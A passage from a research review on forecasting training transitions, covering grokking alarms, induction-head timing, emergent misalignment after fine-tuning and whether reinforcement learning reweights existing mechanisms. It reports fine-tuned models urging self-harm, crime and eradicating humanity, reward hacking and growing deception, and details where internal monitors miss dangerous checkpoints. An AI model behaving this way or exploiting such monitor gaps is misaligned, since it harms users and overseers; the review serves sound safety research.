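Variance can also give false alarms. If the noise strength $\sigma$ doubles, the variance quadruples even if $\lambda$ stays the same. In a training run, the noise depends on the batch size and the learning rate, and developers commonly change the learning rate on a schedule. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on $\sigma$, but estimating it takes a long record. At $\lambda=0.01$, 1,000 steps cover only about ten recovery times, so the estimate is poor near the transition, where it is most needed.

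Transitions in training are also probably not losses of stability in this sense. Barez and colleagues describe one theory in which gradient descent moves past a series of saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat and progress is slow until the weights start moving in a direction that lowers the loss. A network near a saddle point is not in a stable state. The toy model of an ability as a product $abc$ behaves similarly, since its growth starts slowly and speeds up by itself. Neither case has a restoring force that weakens, so there is no reason to expect the signs in the table.

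Sevinchan and colleagues report that even where the theory applies, the classical indicators tend to fail when records are short or noise is correlated over time. They instead trained a transformer on about a million simulated forecasting problems. It detected approaching transitions earlier and more accurately than the classical indicators across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, but none was a neural network in training.

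### Alarms based on the geometry of the loss

Hennick and Corlouer look for general warning signs within neural networks in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). According to Howe, they derive indicators from the eigenvalues of a matrix and find precursors of transitions in four settings. Howe objects that they report no lead time, false-alarm rate, error margins or comparison with simpler signals. Howe has a stake in this criticism, since Howe's own preprint claims to supply what theirs lacks. But Howe's label-free probe failed, which is a good reason to want those numbers before relying on an indicator of this kind.

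Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, does give lead times. The idea is to test whether the order of training steps matters. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. From the current weights, take one step on A and then one on B, which leads to weights $\theta_{AB}$. Then go back and take the steps in the opposite order, which leads to $\theta_{BA}$. If the loss surface is locally flat in the sense that gradients don't change from place to place, the two end points coincide. Otherwise they differ, and Xu calls the scaled difference the commutator defect:

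$$D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches. The alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

Xu applied this rule, unchanged from earlier work on modular arithmetic, to two new tasks. In one, a network turned commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, it tracked how deeply brackets were nested. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and, according to Xu's run-by-run results, in all 15 bracket runs that did. In the slowest command run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000, so 97 percent of the steps leading up to grokking came after the alarm.

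An alarm that always goes off early will do well on this measure even if it contains no information about when grokking will happen. In the bracket task at one learning rate, the alarm went off at step 200 for all three seeds, but grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. An alarm that always went off at the same step would also produce the pattern Xu emphasizes, in which lead time grows slightly faster than the time to grokking $t$ (in proportion to $t^{1.18}$ for the command task). The fastest command run grokked at step 1,700 and the slowest at step 115,000, so an alarm fixed at step 1,000 would give lead times of 700 and 114,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.21.

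The lead times also depend heavily on how grokking is defined. Xu usually requires 98 percent accuracy at three evaluations in a row, but one analysis counts grokking from the first time accuracy reaches 95 percent. For the first of the three bracket seeds, the looser definition moves grokking from step 2,900 to step 600 and shortens the lead time from 2,700 steps to 400.

The false-alarm rate is the larger problem. Xu reports no false positives, but this means only that none of the six control runs without weight decay grokked; the alarm may still have gone off in them. In the companion paper on arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), two of the six operations never led to grokking, yet their defect rose to between 30 and 50 times its starting value, well past the factor of ten in the alarm rule. Successful runs eventually went above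 500 times, but the two groups overlapped early in training, and Xu concedes that the separation is "only apparent retrospectively". A higher threshold would separate these runs, but it would delay the alarm and would still need to be tested on new runs.

Xu's interventions show that the geometry contributes to grokking. Suppressing the part of each training step that falls outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task. Increasing the defect sped up grokking in the bracket task, helped in the command task only when the increase was small, and had no effect in modular arithmetic. A high defect seems to be one of the conditions for grokking, but it doesn't mean that grokking will follow.

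### Forecasts from the first steps, or from none

Some forecasts use only the start of a run, rather than tracking a precursor throughout it. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps of training on modular addition. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the map of these early oscillations resembled the map of which networks had generalised by step 10,000.

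This predicts whether grokking will happen, but not when. The team compared the two maps without fixing a threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate. Large learning rates also increased the oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking. Because the networks had different settings, a developer would also want to know how much the oscillations improve a prediction based on the settings alone.

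Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show a network will never generalise, since nobody can train it forever. They fitted a curve to predict the usual time to grokking from the amount of training data. If a network still hadn't generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted time, they stopped training and counted it as a failure. Some of these networks might have generalised later.

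The settings alone can predict a good deal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads form is roughly

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in each batch and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23 percent fewer steps but 55 percent more tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986.

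So it is possible to predict roughly when a new mechanism will form before the run has saved its first checkpoint. Even if the run has no earlier trend to extrapolate, as the second premise claims, there can be a trend across runs. This trend can only be used to forecast a mechanism that many earlier runs have already produced.

The formula gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues found little variation among three seeds in the configurations they repeated, but the slowest of Howe's 30 identically configured runs took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. A developer could use the formula to decide when to start saving checkpoints more often, then use the previous-token head to narrow the forecast for that particular run. Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads didn't form in natural text when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Such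 runs could be used to test an alarm for false positives.

### How much of the evidence is prospective?

Barez and colleagues argue that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, and they want prospective tests before anyone relies on such signals. Most of this work is retrospective. For example, Notsawo's team compared early oscillations with outcomes it already had. Xu's alarm rule has the advantage of coming from earlier experiments, but without a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how likely an alarm is to be right.

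Howe's blind tests are an exception. Howe fixed the rule, trained new models and scored the rule once, as the survey recommends. The tests cover 25 successful runs of small transformers, all learning the ability whose mechanism researchers understand best. They show that a transition can be forecast when the precursor is known and other uses of that precursor have been ruled out. No comparable test exists yet for a capability whose parts nobody has identified.

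The survey's example of an explicit forecasting problem is predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training text. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to do this using smaller models and partly trained checkpoints. They argued that missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run. This argument depends on developers making the forecast before the full run begins. An alarm in the middle of a frontier run would interrupt the run itself, so developers would be much less willing to tolerate false alarms.

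## Does reweighting an existing disposition give usable warning?

Howe's tests show that a monitor can sometimes forecast a new mechanism. According to premises 4 and 5, reweighting should be easier to forecast, because the disposition being strengthened already exists and can be measured.

Emergent misalignment, a change in a model's disposition rather than its skills, is the best test of this question so far. Many teams have produced it, and the fine-tuning runs are short enough for researchers to examine the model every ten training steps.

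### Harmful answers outside the training subject

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

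*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that insecure code is one of many triggers for broad misalignment. The researchers generated bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these datasets made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Other teams have since produced the effect with other kinds of training, including reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is graded.

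When fine-tuning makes a model misaligned, it must strengthen or add something rather than simply wear away the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had no safety training to lose.

Most studies measure the effect much as Betley's team did. The fine-tuned model answers a small set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The misalignment score is the share of coherent answers with an alignment grade below 30.

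### Signs that the disposition was already there

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations while the model processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they ran the evaluation questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most.

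They tested each candidate's causal effect by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds in pretraining text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

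Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. A malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss on the fine-tuning examples. But the character also has views about humanity and about how to make money, so the model becomes misaligned on those subjects too.

The steering result is the best evidence for reweighting. Steering, like forcing open the colour gate in the networks of Löwe and colleagues, tests whether a pathway already works before training makes the model use it. The steered model misbehaves without any training, so the parts that turn the steering direction into harmful answers must already have worked.

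However, steering doesn't reveal what activates the feature. In the original model, an ordinary question about money hardly activates the toxic persona. Fine-tuning might strengthen an existing weak link between ordinary questions and the persona, or it might build a new link, which would be a new combination rather than reweighting.

The fine-tuning itself can be extremely simple. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices to add to them. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's team (2025) induced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible version, a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For an input $x$, such an adapter changes the layer's output by

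$$\Delta W x = (a\cdot x)\,b,$$

where training sets the lists of numbers $a$ and $b$. The adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction $b$, by an amount that depends on a single number, $a\cdot x$. It is hard to see how this could build an elaborate new mechanism, so the rest of the network must already know what to do with $b$. But $a$ is a new rule for when to add it, which again leaves room for a new combination.

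The starting model also contains some information about what will go wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict fine-grained alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations recorded on the evaluation questions beforehand. Misalignment varies from question to question, so this could help a developer choose which questions to test, but not predict when misalignment will start.

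### How steady strengthening can look sudden

Even if fine-tuning strengthens an old disposition at a perfectly steady rate, behavioural tests can show a jump. Let $p$ be the probability of a bad response, and suppose that its log-odds,

$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

start at −9.2 and rise by 0.01 with every training step.

| Step | Log-odds | Probability of a bad response | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
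| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 230 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 545 | −3.75 | 2.3% | 1 in 44 |
| 920 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |

The main test that Wang and colleagues used has 44 questions. If a developer collected one answer to each, most tests before step 400 would find no bad answers, and the developer would expect a single one near step 545. Over the next 375 steps, bad responses go from rare to half of all responses. Sampling 1,000 answers at each checkpoint would give the first hint around step 230, but this requires more than twenty times as many answers.

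As in the earlier example of a steadily strengthening mechanism, perfect internal readings would lie on a straight line from the first step, but noise makes the line harder to extend. Suppose the developer takes a reading every 50 steps, each with a typical error of 0.5. After five readings, at step 200, the fitted slope is 0.01 give or take 0.003, and the forecast is still vague, with half of responses expected to be bad somewhere between about step 720 and step 1,300. After eleven readings, at step 500, the range has narrowed to between steps 860 and 990. Only 1.5 percent of responses are bad at that point, so a small behavioural test would find little.

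Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and found misalignment once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature is therefore useful for checking a dataset, because it can reveal a small share of bad data that the behavioural test misses. But each data point is a separate model at the end of its training, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature rises many steps before the behaviour changes within one run.

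A continuous score can also be computed from the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, without examining its internals. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) paired an aligned and a misaligned answer to each question and took the difference between their average log-probabilities per token. This score can change long before the model would write the misaligned answer itself. After fine-tuning, it had risen on nine of ten validation questions in each of three models. However, they compared only the start and end of training, and they caution that the score doesn't directly estimate how often a model misbehaves.

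### A monitor built from seven traits

The persona vectors of Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) are an internal measure that takes less compute to build than a sparse autoencoder. To make one, researchers have a model produce answers with and without a trait, such as evil, and take the difference between its average activations in the two cases. They can then check whether fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along this vector.

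A team at the University of Maryland extended this idea to seven traits in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, the team wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. The direction for trait $t$ is the normalised difference between the average activations in the two conditions,

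$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint $k$, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations at the last token of each prompt, and compute how far the average has moved along each direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\left(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t.$$

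The team measures drift from the model's average activation, so the model doesn't have to write any answers. If the average has moved 3 units overall and 2 units along the power-seeking direction, the drift in power-seeking is 2. The team divides each of the seven drifts by the size of the original activation to make them comparable across models.

To turn the seven drifts into an alarm, the team fine-tuned each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four calibration datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary maths problems. They measured the drifts and the misalignment score every ten steps, then fitted a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to estimate the score from the drifts. The alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 6 percent, their threshold for a dangerous checkpoint.

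They tested it on three datasets that had played no part in the calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. These runs supplied 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). The alternatives did worse:

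| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A monitor using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 percent, so the choice of directions matters. This partly supports premise 4, since directions that existed before fine-tuning carry most of the information needed to detect the change. The trait names are less reliable, since a version with only the honesty direction missed 2.8 percent, while one with harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed every dangerous checkpoint of the Llama model.

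### Accurate detection with almost no lead time

The monitor is much better at detecting misalignment than at predicting it. In the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misalignment score passed 6 percent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. The Maryland team recommends the monitor as a way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, since it takes little compute, but doesn't claim that it gives consistent advance warning.

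This is partly because the random forest was trained to estimate the current checkpoint's misalignment score, so a perfect version would trigger exactly when the score passed 6 percent and give no advance warning. A developer could try to get earlier warning by lowering the alarm threshold or extrapolating the trend in the last few estimates. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that some early signal exists. It is not yet known whether that signal would give many steps of warning at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

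The behavioural test is also too coarse to date the onset precisely. It uses 72 questions with one answer each, so a model must give five bad answers to exceed 6 percent. A model whose true rate is 6 percent would score between about 3 and 9 percent in two out of three repetitions. An alarm that seems to arrive one checkpoint early or late may therefore have been on time.

For fine-tuning, a lead time of zero may be good enough, because the developer can go back to the last safe checkpoint and may lose little task performance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models every few steps as they learned to write insecure code over 40 steps. On average, 93 percent of the learning took place before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping in time would have avoided the problem entirely while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. These were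 ordinary behavioural tests, so in such a case an internal monitor would mainly save the work of generating and grading answers.

### Large but harmless drift, and changed settings

A training run can move a model a long way in activation space without making it dangerous. The Maryland team tested this with pairs of runs on the same 1,000 questions about extreme sports, one with reckless answers and the other with cautious ones. Final misalignment scores were 7 to 26 percent after reckless training and below 1 percent after cautious training. Yet cautious training moved the Llama model 72 percent as far as reckless training did, and the Qwen model 65 percent as far, so it would have been hard to tell the two kinds of run apart by distance alone.

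The seven-trait monitor handled most of these pairs well because it also takes the direction of the drift into account. Across all four models, it missed 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 0.9 percent of safe ones. But on Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. A simpler linear version missed all eight and flagged all 45 safe checkpoints from Mistral. A developer training one model therefore can't rely on the average over four to estimate the error rate for that model.

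The main test also had only twelve harmless runs, meaning runs that stayed below 6 percent throughout. The monitor raised no alarm in any of them, but zero alarms in twelve runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22 percent per run, by the formula applied to Howe's negatives. The runs on cautious sports advice are the harder test, because all twelve of these runs used the number sequences, which caused little drift.

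The training method makes an even bigger difference. With LoRA, drift along the main direction built up over about 60 steps, but when all the weights were trained, it levelled off within 10. In these runs 382 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous, compared with 217 with LoRA, and the monitor, still set up for LoRA, missed 21.7 percent of the dangerous ones. Recalibration can lower that figure, but it can't reveal a trend that is over by the first checkpoint. Premise 5 would fail even if the strengthened disposition were as old as the model, because it grew too fast for the spacing of the checkpoints.

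The team found further limits when it changed the model or the length of training:

- Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, although it missed none from Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size.
- During 626 steps of harmless training on general instructions, an alarm based only on drift along the main direction went off at about 69 percent of checkpoints. An alarm that also took the step number into account kept false alarms below 3 percent for all four models.
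- When a model was already misaligned at the start, the monitor never went off, presumably because it measures distance from the starting point.

Calibration also needs examples of dangerous checkpoints. When the team removed all harmful advice and the reckless sports answers from the calibration data, the monitor missed 68 percent of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. The removal left at most three dangerous checkpoints for calibration in three of the four models. A developer may therefore have to deliberately produce something like a disposition before a monitor can warn about it.

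### Fragile effects and unstable signatures

If emergent misalignment strengthens an existing disposition, it should also be easy to weaken. Wang and colleagues found that it was when they fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on secure code, in batches of four examples. Within 35 steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the last round. A rapid recovery is therefore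 weak evidence about mechanisms unless researchers match the datasets on superficial features such as length. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which concerns another model and other data.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the onset. Turner's team had reported that the LoRA weights turn sharply when misalignment sets in. To detect such a turn, one compares the weights $v$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and later:

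$$\cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\right).$$

This measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they double back. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 in the first round of training, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. In later rounds the curve had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse. The comparison is looser than it could be because the spike comes from runs with a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates come from runs with larger adapters, but Rao and colleagues describe the same irregular pattern in both kinds of run.

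A monitor that raised an alarm at every sharp turn in the weights would be unreliable in this set-up. The finding has less bearing on the trait directions, which measure activations and come from the model before training. Rao and colleagues studied one model. They stress that they did reproduce emergent misalignment, though they question how robust it is.

The score that everyone tries to predict is a problem too. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,202 test items for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how far each behaviour moved from its original rate $r$ towards the maximum,

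$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

where $r'$ is the rate after fine-tuning. If a model deceives in 60 percent of the test cases before fine-tuning and in 72 percent after it, $\Delta$ is 0.3.

The standard score on eight of Betley's questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical standard scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Fine-tuning on wrong maths gave an average standard score of zero, although deception had risen by 0.31.

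This matters for the Maryland results because both the calibration and the reported accuracy depend on a score of this type. If a model becomes more deceptive while its standard score stays below 6 percent, the evaluation counts the absence of an alarm as correct. The team checked its alarm against a second test with 140 prompts about the seven traits, and the two agreed on 96.4 percent of checkpoints. That is reassuring about the traits the test covers, but it doesn't show when deception began to grow or whether the alarm would have detected it.

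One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any behaviour. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA has less effect on its unusual architecture, in which the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. If so, its resistance may reflect the training method more than the dispositions the model contains.

### Is it really reweighting?

If different bad datasets strengthen the same disposition, the fine-tuned models should rely on some of the same parts. Haseeb and Tahir tested this with three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much copying each one into the original model moved that model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies, whereas random rankings would produce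 about 0.001 such heads on average. But copies of one model are bound to have much in common, so their rankings could easily overlap more than random ones even without a shared disposition.

They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the same heads' output in the original model, and sampled 16 answers to each of nine test questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With five random heads restored |
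|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads therefore contribute to the misalignment, most clearly in the financial and sports models. Moving the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another restored between 59 and 119 percent of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. So the heads seem to function similarly in all three copies.

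This mostly supports a shared mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning. The three heads exist in the original model, as every head does, but their original outputs don't produce the misalignment. Fine-tuning may have amplified a function they already had or given them a new one. Replacing a head's output also undoes any change that reached it from earlier layers, so the test can't show where the change began. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found a complete circuit, and the results come from a single small model.

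Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues list three accounts: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona, the model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply, or properties of the training process produce the effect. The experiments behind each account used different models and data, so they don't show which account is right.

Reweighting is the best current interpretation, but it isn't established. Steering shows that the later part of the mechanism, which turns the toxic persona direction into harmful answers, is present before fine-tuning. The case for reweighting is strongest for that part and weakest for whatever activates the direction on ordinary questions. Researchers could settle the question by collecting the rare bad answers that a model gives before and early in fine-tuning, and testing whether the heads and features that cause them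 also cause the frequent bad answers later. Wang's team and Haseeb and Tahir ran their causal tests only on models from before and after fine-tuning.

A monitor can work without an answer to this question. Even if fine-tuning builds a new link to an old persona, the persona becomes more active, and a developer who tracks it can see that. But the developer needs to know which feature to track. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity on the fine-tuning examples had changed, without using any test for misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person could read through 100 features, but would have to recognise the dangerous ones before the model's behaviour had shown what they do.

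## Does reinforcement learning create mechanisms or reweight them?

In fine-tuning, a developer can read the training examples before training. This is not possible in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its answers during training, but a developer can sample answers from the starting model. If reinforcement learning only reweights existing mechanisms, the behaviours it will strengthen should occasionally appear in those samples, which would give warning before training begins. If it creates new mechanisms, the samples may show no sign of the behaviours that will emerge.

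### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually approach this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and pass@k averages this chance over all the problems in a test. A problem with $p=0.02$ looks hopeless at $k=1$, but the model solves it within 64 attempts 73 percent of the time, and within 256 attempts 99 percent of the time.

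If the base model, before reinforcement learning, succeeds within $k$ samples, researchers usually infer that the capability was already reachable and that training only made it more reliable. If the base model still fails at large $k$ but the trained model succeeds, training seems to have added something.

Neither result identifies a mechanism. A model that guesses at random among 50 plausible whole numbers also has a 2 percent chance per attempt, so it too scores 73 percent at $k=64$, though it cannot solve the problem. Even when the base model's reasoning is sound, its rare successes may come from different parts of the network than the trained model's frequent ones. A model may also contain a working mechanism but fail every time because it stops too early. Distinguishing these cases would require causal tests on both models.

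### Evidence for amplification

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each (small $k$), but the base models solved more when allowed many (large $k$). The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

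A two-problem test shows how the pass@$k$ curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 30 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Training raises pass@1 from 16 to 45 percent, but at $k=256$ the base model scores over 99 percent and the trained model scores 50 percent.

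Because pass@k averages over problems, a base model can score higher than the RL-trained model at large $k$ and still fail on a few problems that the RL-trained model solves. Someone worried about one dangerous skill has to compare the two models problem by problem.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They picked 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, which solved all 29. A single sample was right 23.5 percent of the time on average, far too often to be explained by guessing, so most of these problems were already well within the base model's ability. By the formula applied to Howe's negatives,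 29 successes out of 29 are still consistent with the base model being unable to solve up to 10 percent of such problems.

They also looked inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, the features of one have no fixed relation to those of the next. Du and colleagues instead trained a single one on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints and kept it fixed, so that each feature meant the same direction throughout. They measured the drift of feature $f$ as the change in its average activity from the first checkpoint to the last,

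$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0).$$

Only about ten features changed much, mostly in the last layers. Those that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step, while those that weakened respond to things like the objects and units in the problem. This fits the change in behaviour. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, and the share of answers with a valid wrapper rose from 9 to 53 percent, while accuracy regardless of the wrapper rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. When the team added the strengthened features to the base model's activations, without any training, 60 percent of its answers had the wrapper. As with the toxic persona in GPT-4o, the parts of the base model that respond to these features must already have worked before training.

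In Du and colleagues' study, about 86 percent of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps, although they describe the internal change as gradual. They saved checkpoints 50 steps apart, so by the time a monitor had the two checkpoints it needed to extrapolate, most of the change would already have happened.

Their own results also limit the amplification view. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of the wrapper rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which they count as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The test with 64 samples used a different model, so it doesn't show whether this gain was already reachable too.

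A second qualification concerns a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Ablating them cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 36 to 24 percent, while ablating formatting features made almost no difference. These features weren't new, since they were also active in the base model's rare correct answers. But forcing them on in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Their activity fades as the base model writes but persists in the trained model. The experiment can't show whether an old part that grew stronger or a new combination of parts sustains it.

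The fixed dictionary also cannot reliably rule out new features, because it leaves about half of the activation variance unexplained. The paper announces a synthetic test with features known in advance, which would show whether the method can find a new one, but reports no results from it.

Attention heads provide separate evidence that reinforcement learning reuses existing mechanisms. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and then continued with reinforcement learning. At each stage they searched for the heads that matter for answering chemistry questions. Of the 297 they found in the original model, about 68 percent still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 percent after fine-tuning alone.

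Chance alone would produce much of these overlaps, because each circuit contains about half of the model's heads. A random set as large as the circuit after reinforcement learning would include 51 percent of the original circuit's heads, and one as large as the fine-tuned model's circuit would include 46 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved more of the circuit than chance would, but not much more. A head can also stay in the circuit but change its function, as when some function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

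### Evidence for creation

The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates mechanisms comes from an experiment that controlled what the starting model knew. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Some questions required memorised facts, some required facts given in the prompt, and the hard ones required both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor, the model might have to find out who the editor is from the prompt and recall who her partner is from memory.

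The team fine-tuned one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the two skills separately and another directly on combined questions. They then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning on combined questions and compared pass@k before and after, with up to 512 samples. In the version that had learned the combined task directly, the before and after scores met by 32 samples, so reinforcement learning had only amplified abilities the model already had. In the version that had learned the skills separately, the score after reinforcement learning was still well above the earlier score at 512 samples.

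Creation in this sense required both skills. When the team taught only one of them first, reinforcement learning produced far less generalisation. The team also gave two models just enough practice on combined questions to match the starting score of the model that had learned both skills separately. Reinforcement learning hardly improved those two, but it nearly doubled the score of the model with both skills. The starting score on the combined task was therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning would add, and the component skills were a better one. A developer can therefore get some warning of a new combination by testing for its component skills, much as Howe did with the previous-token head.

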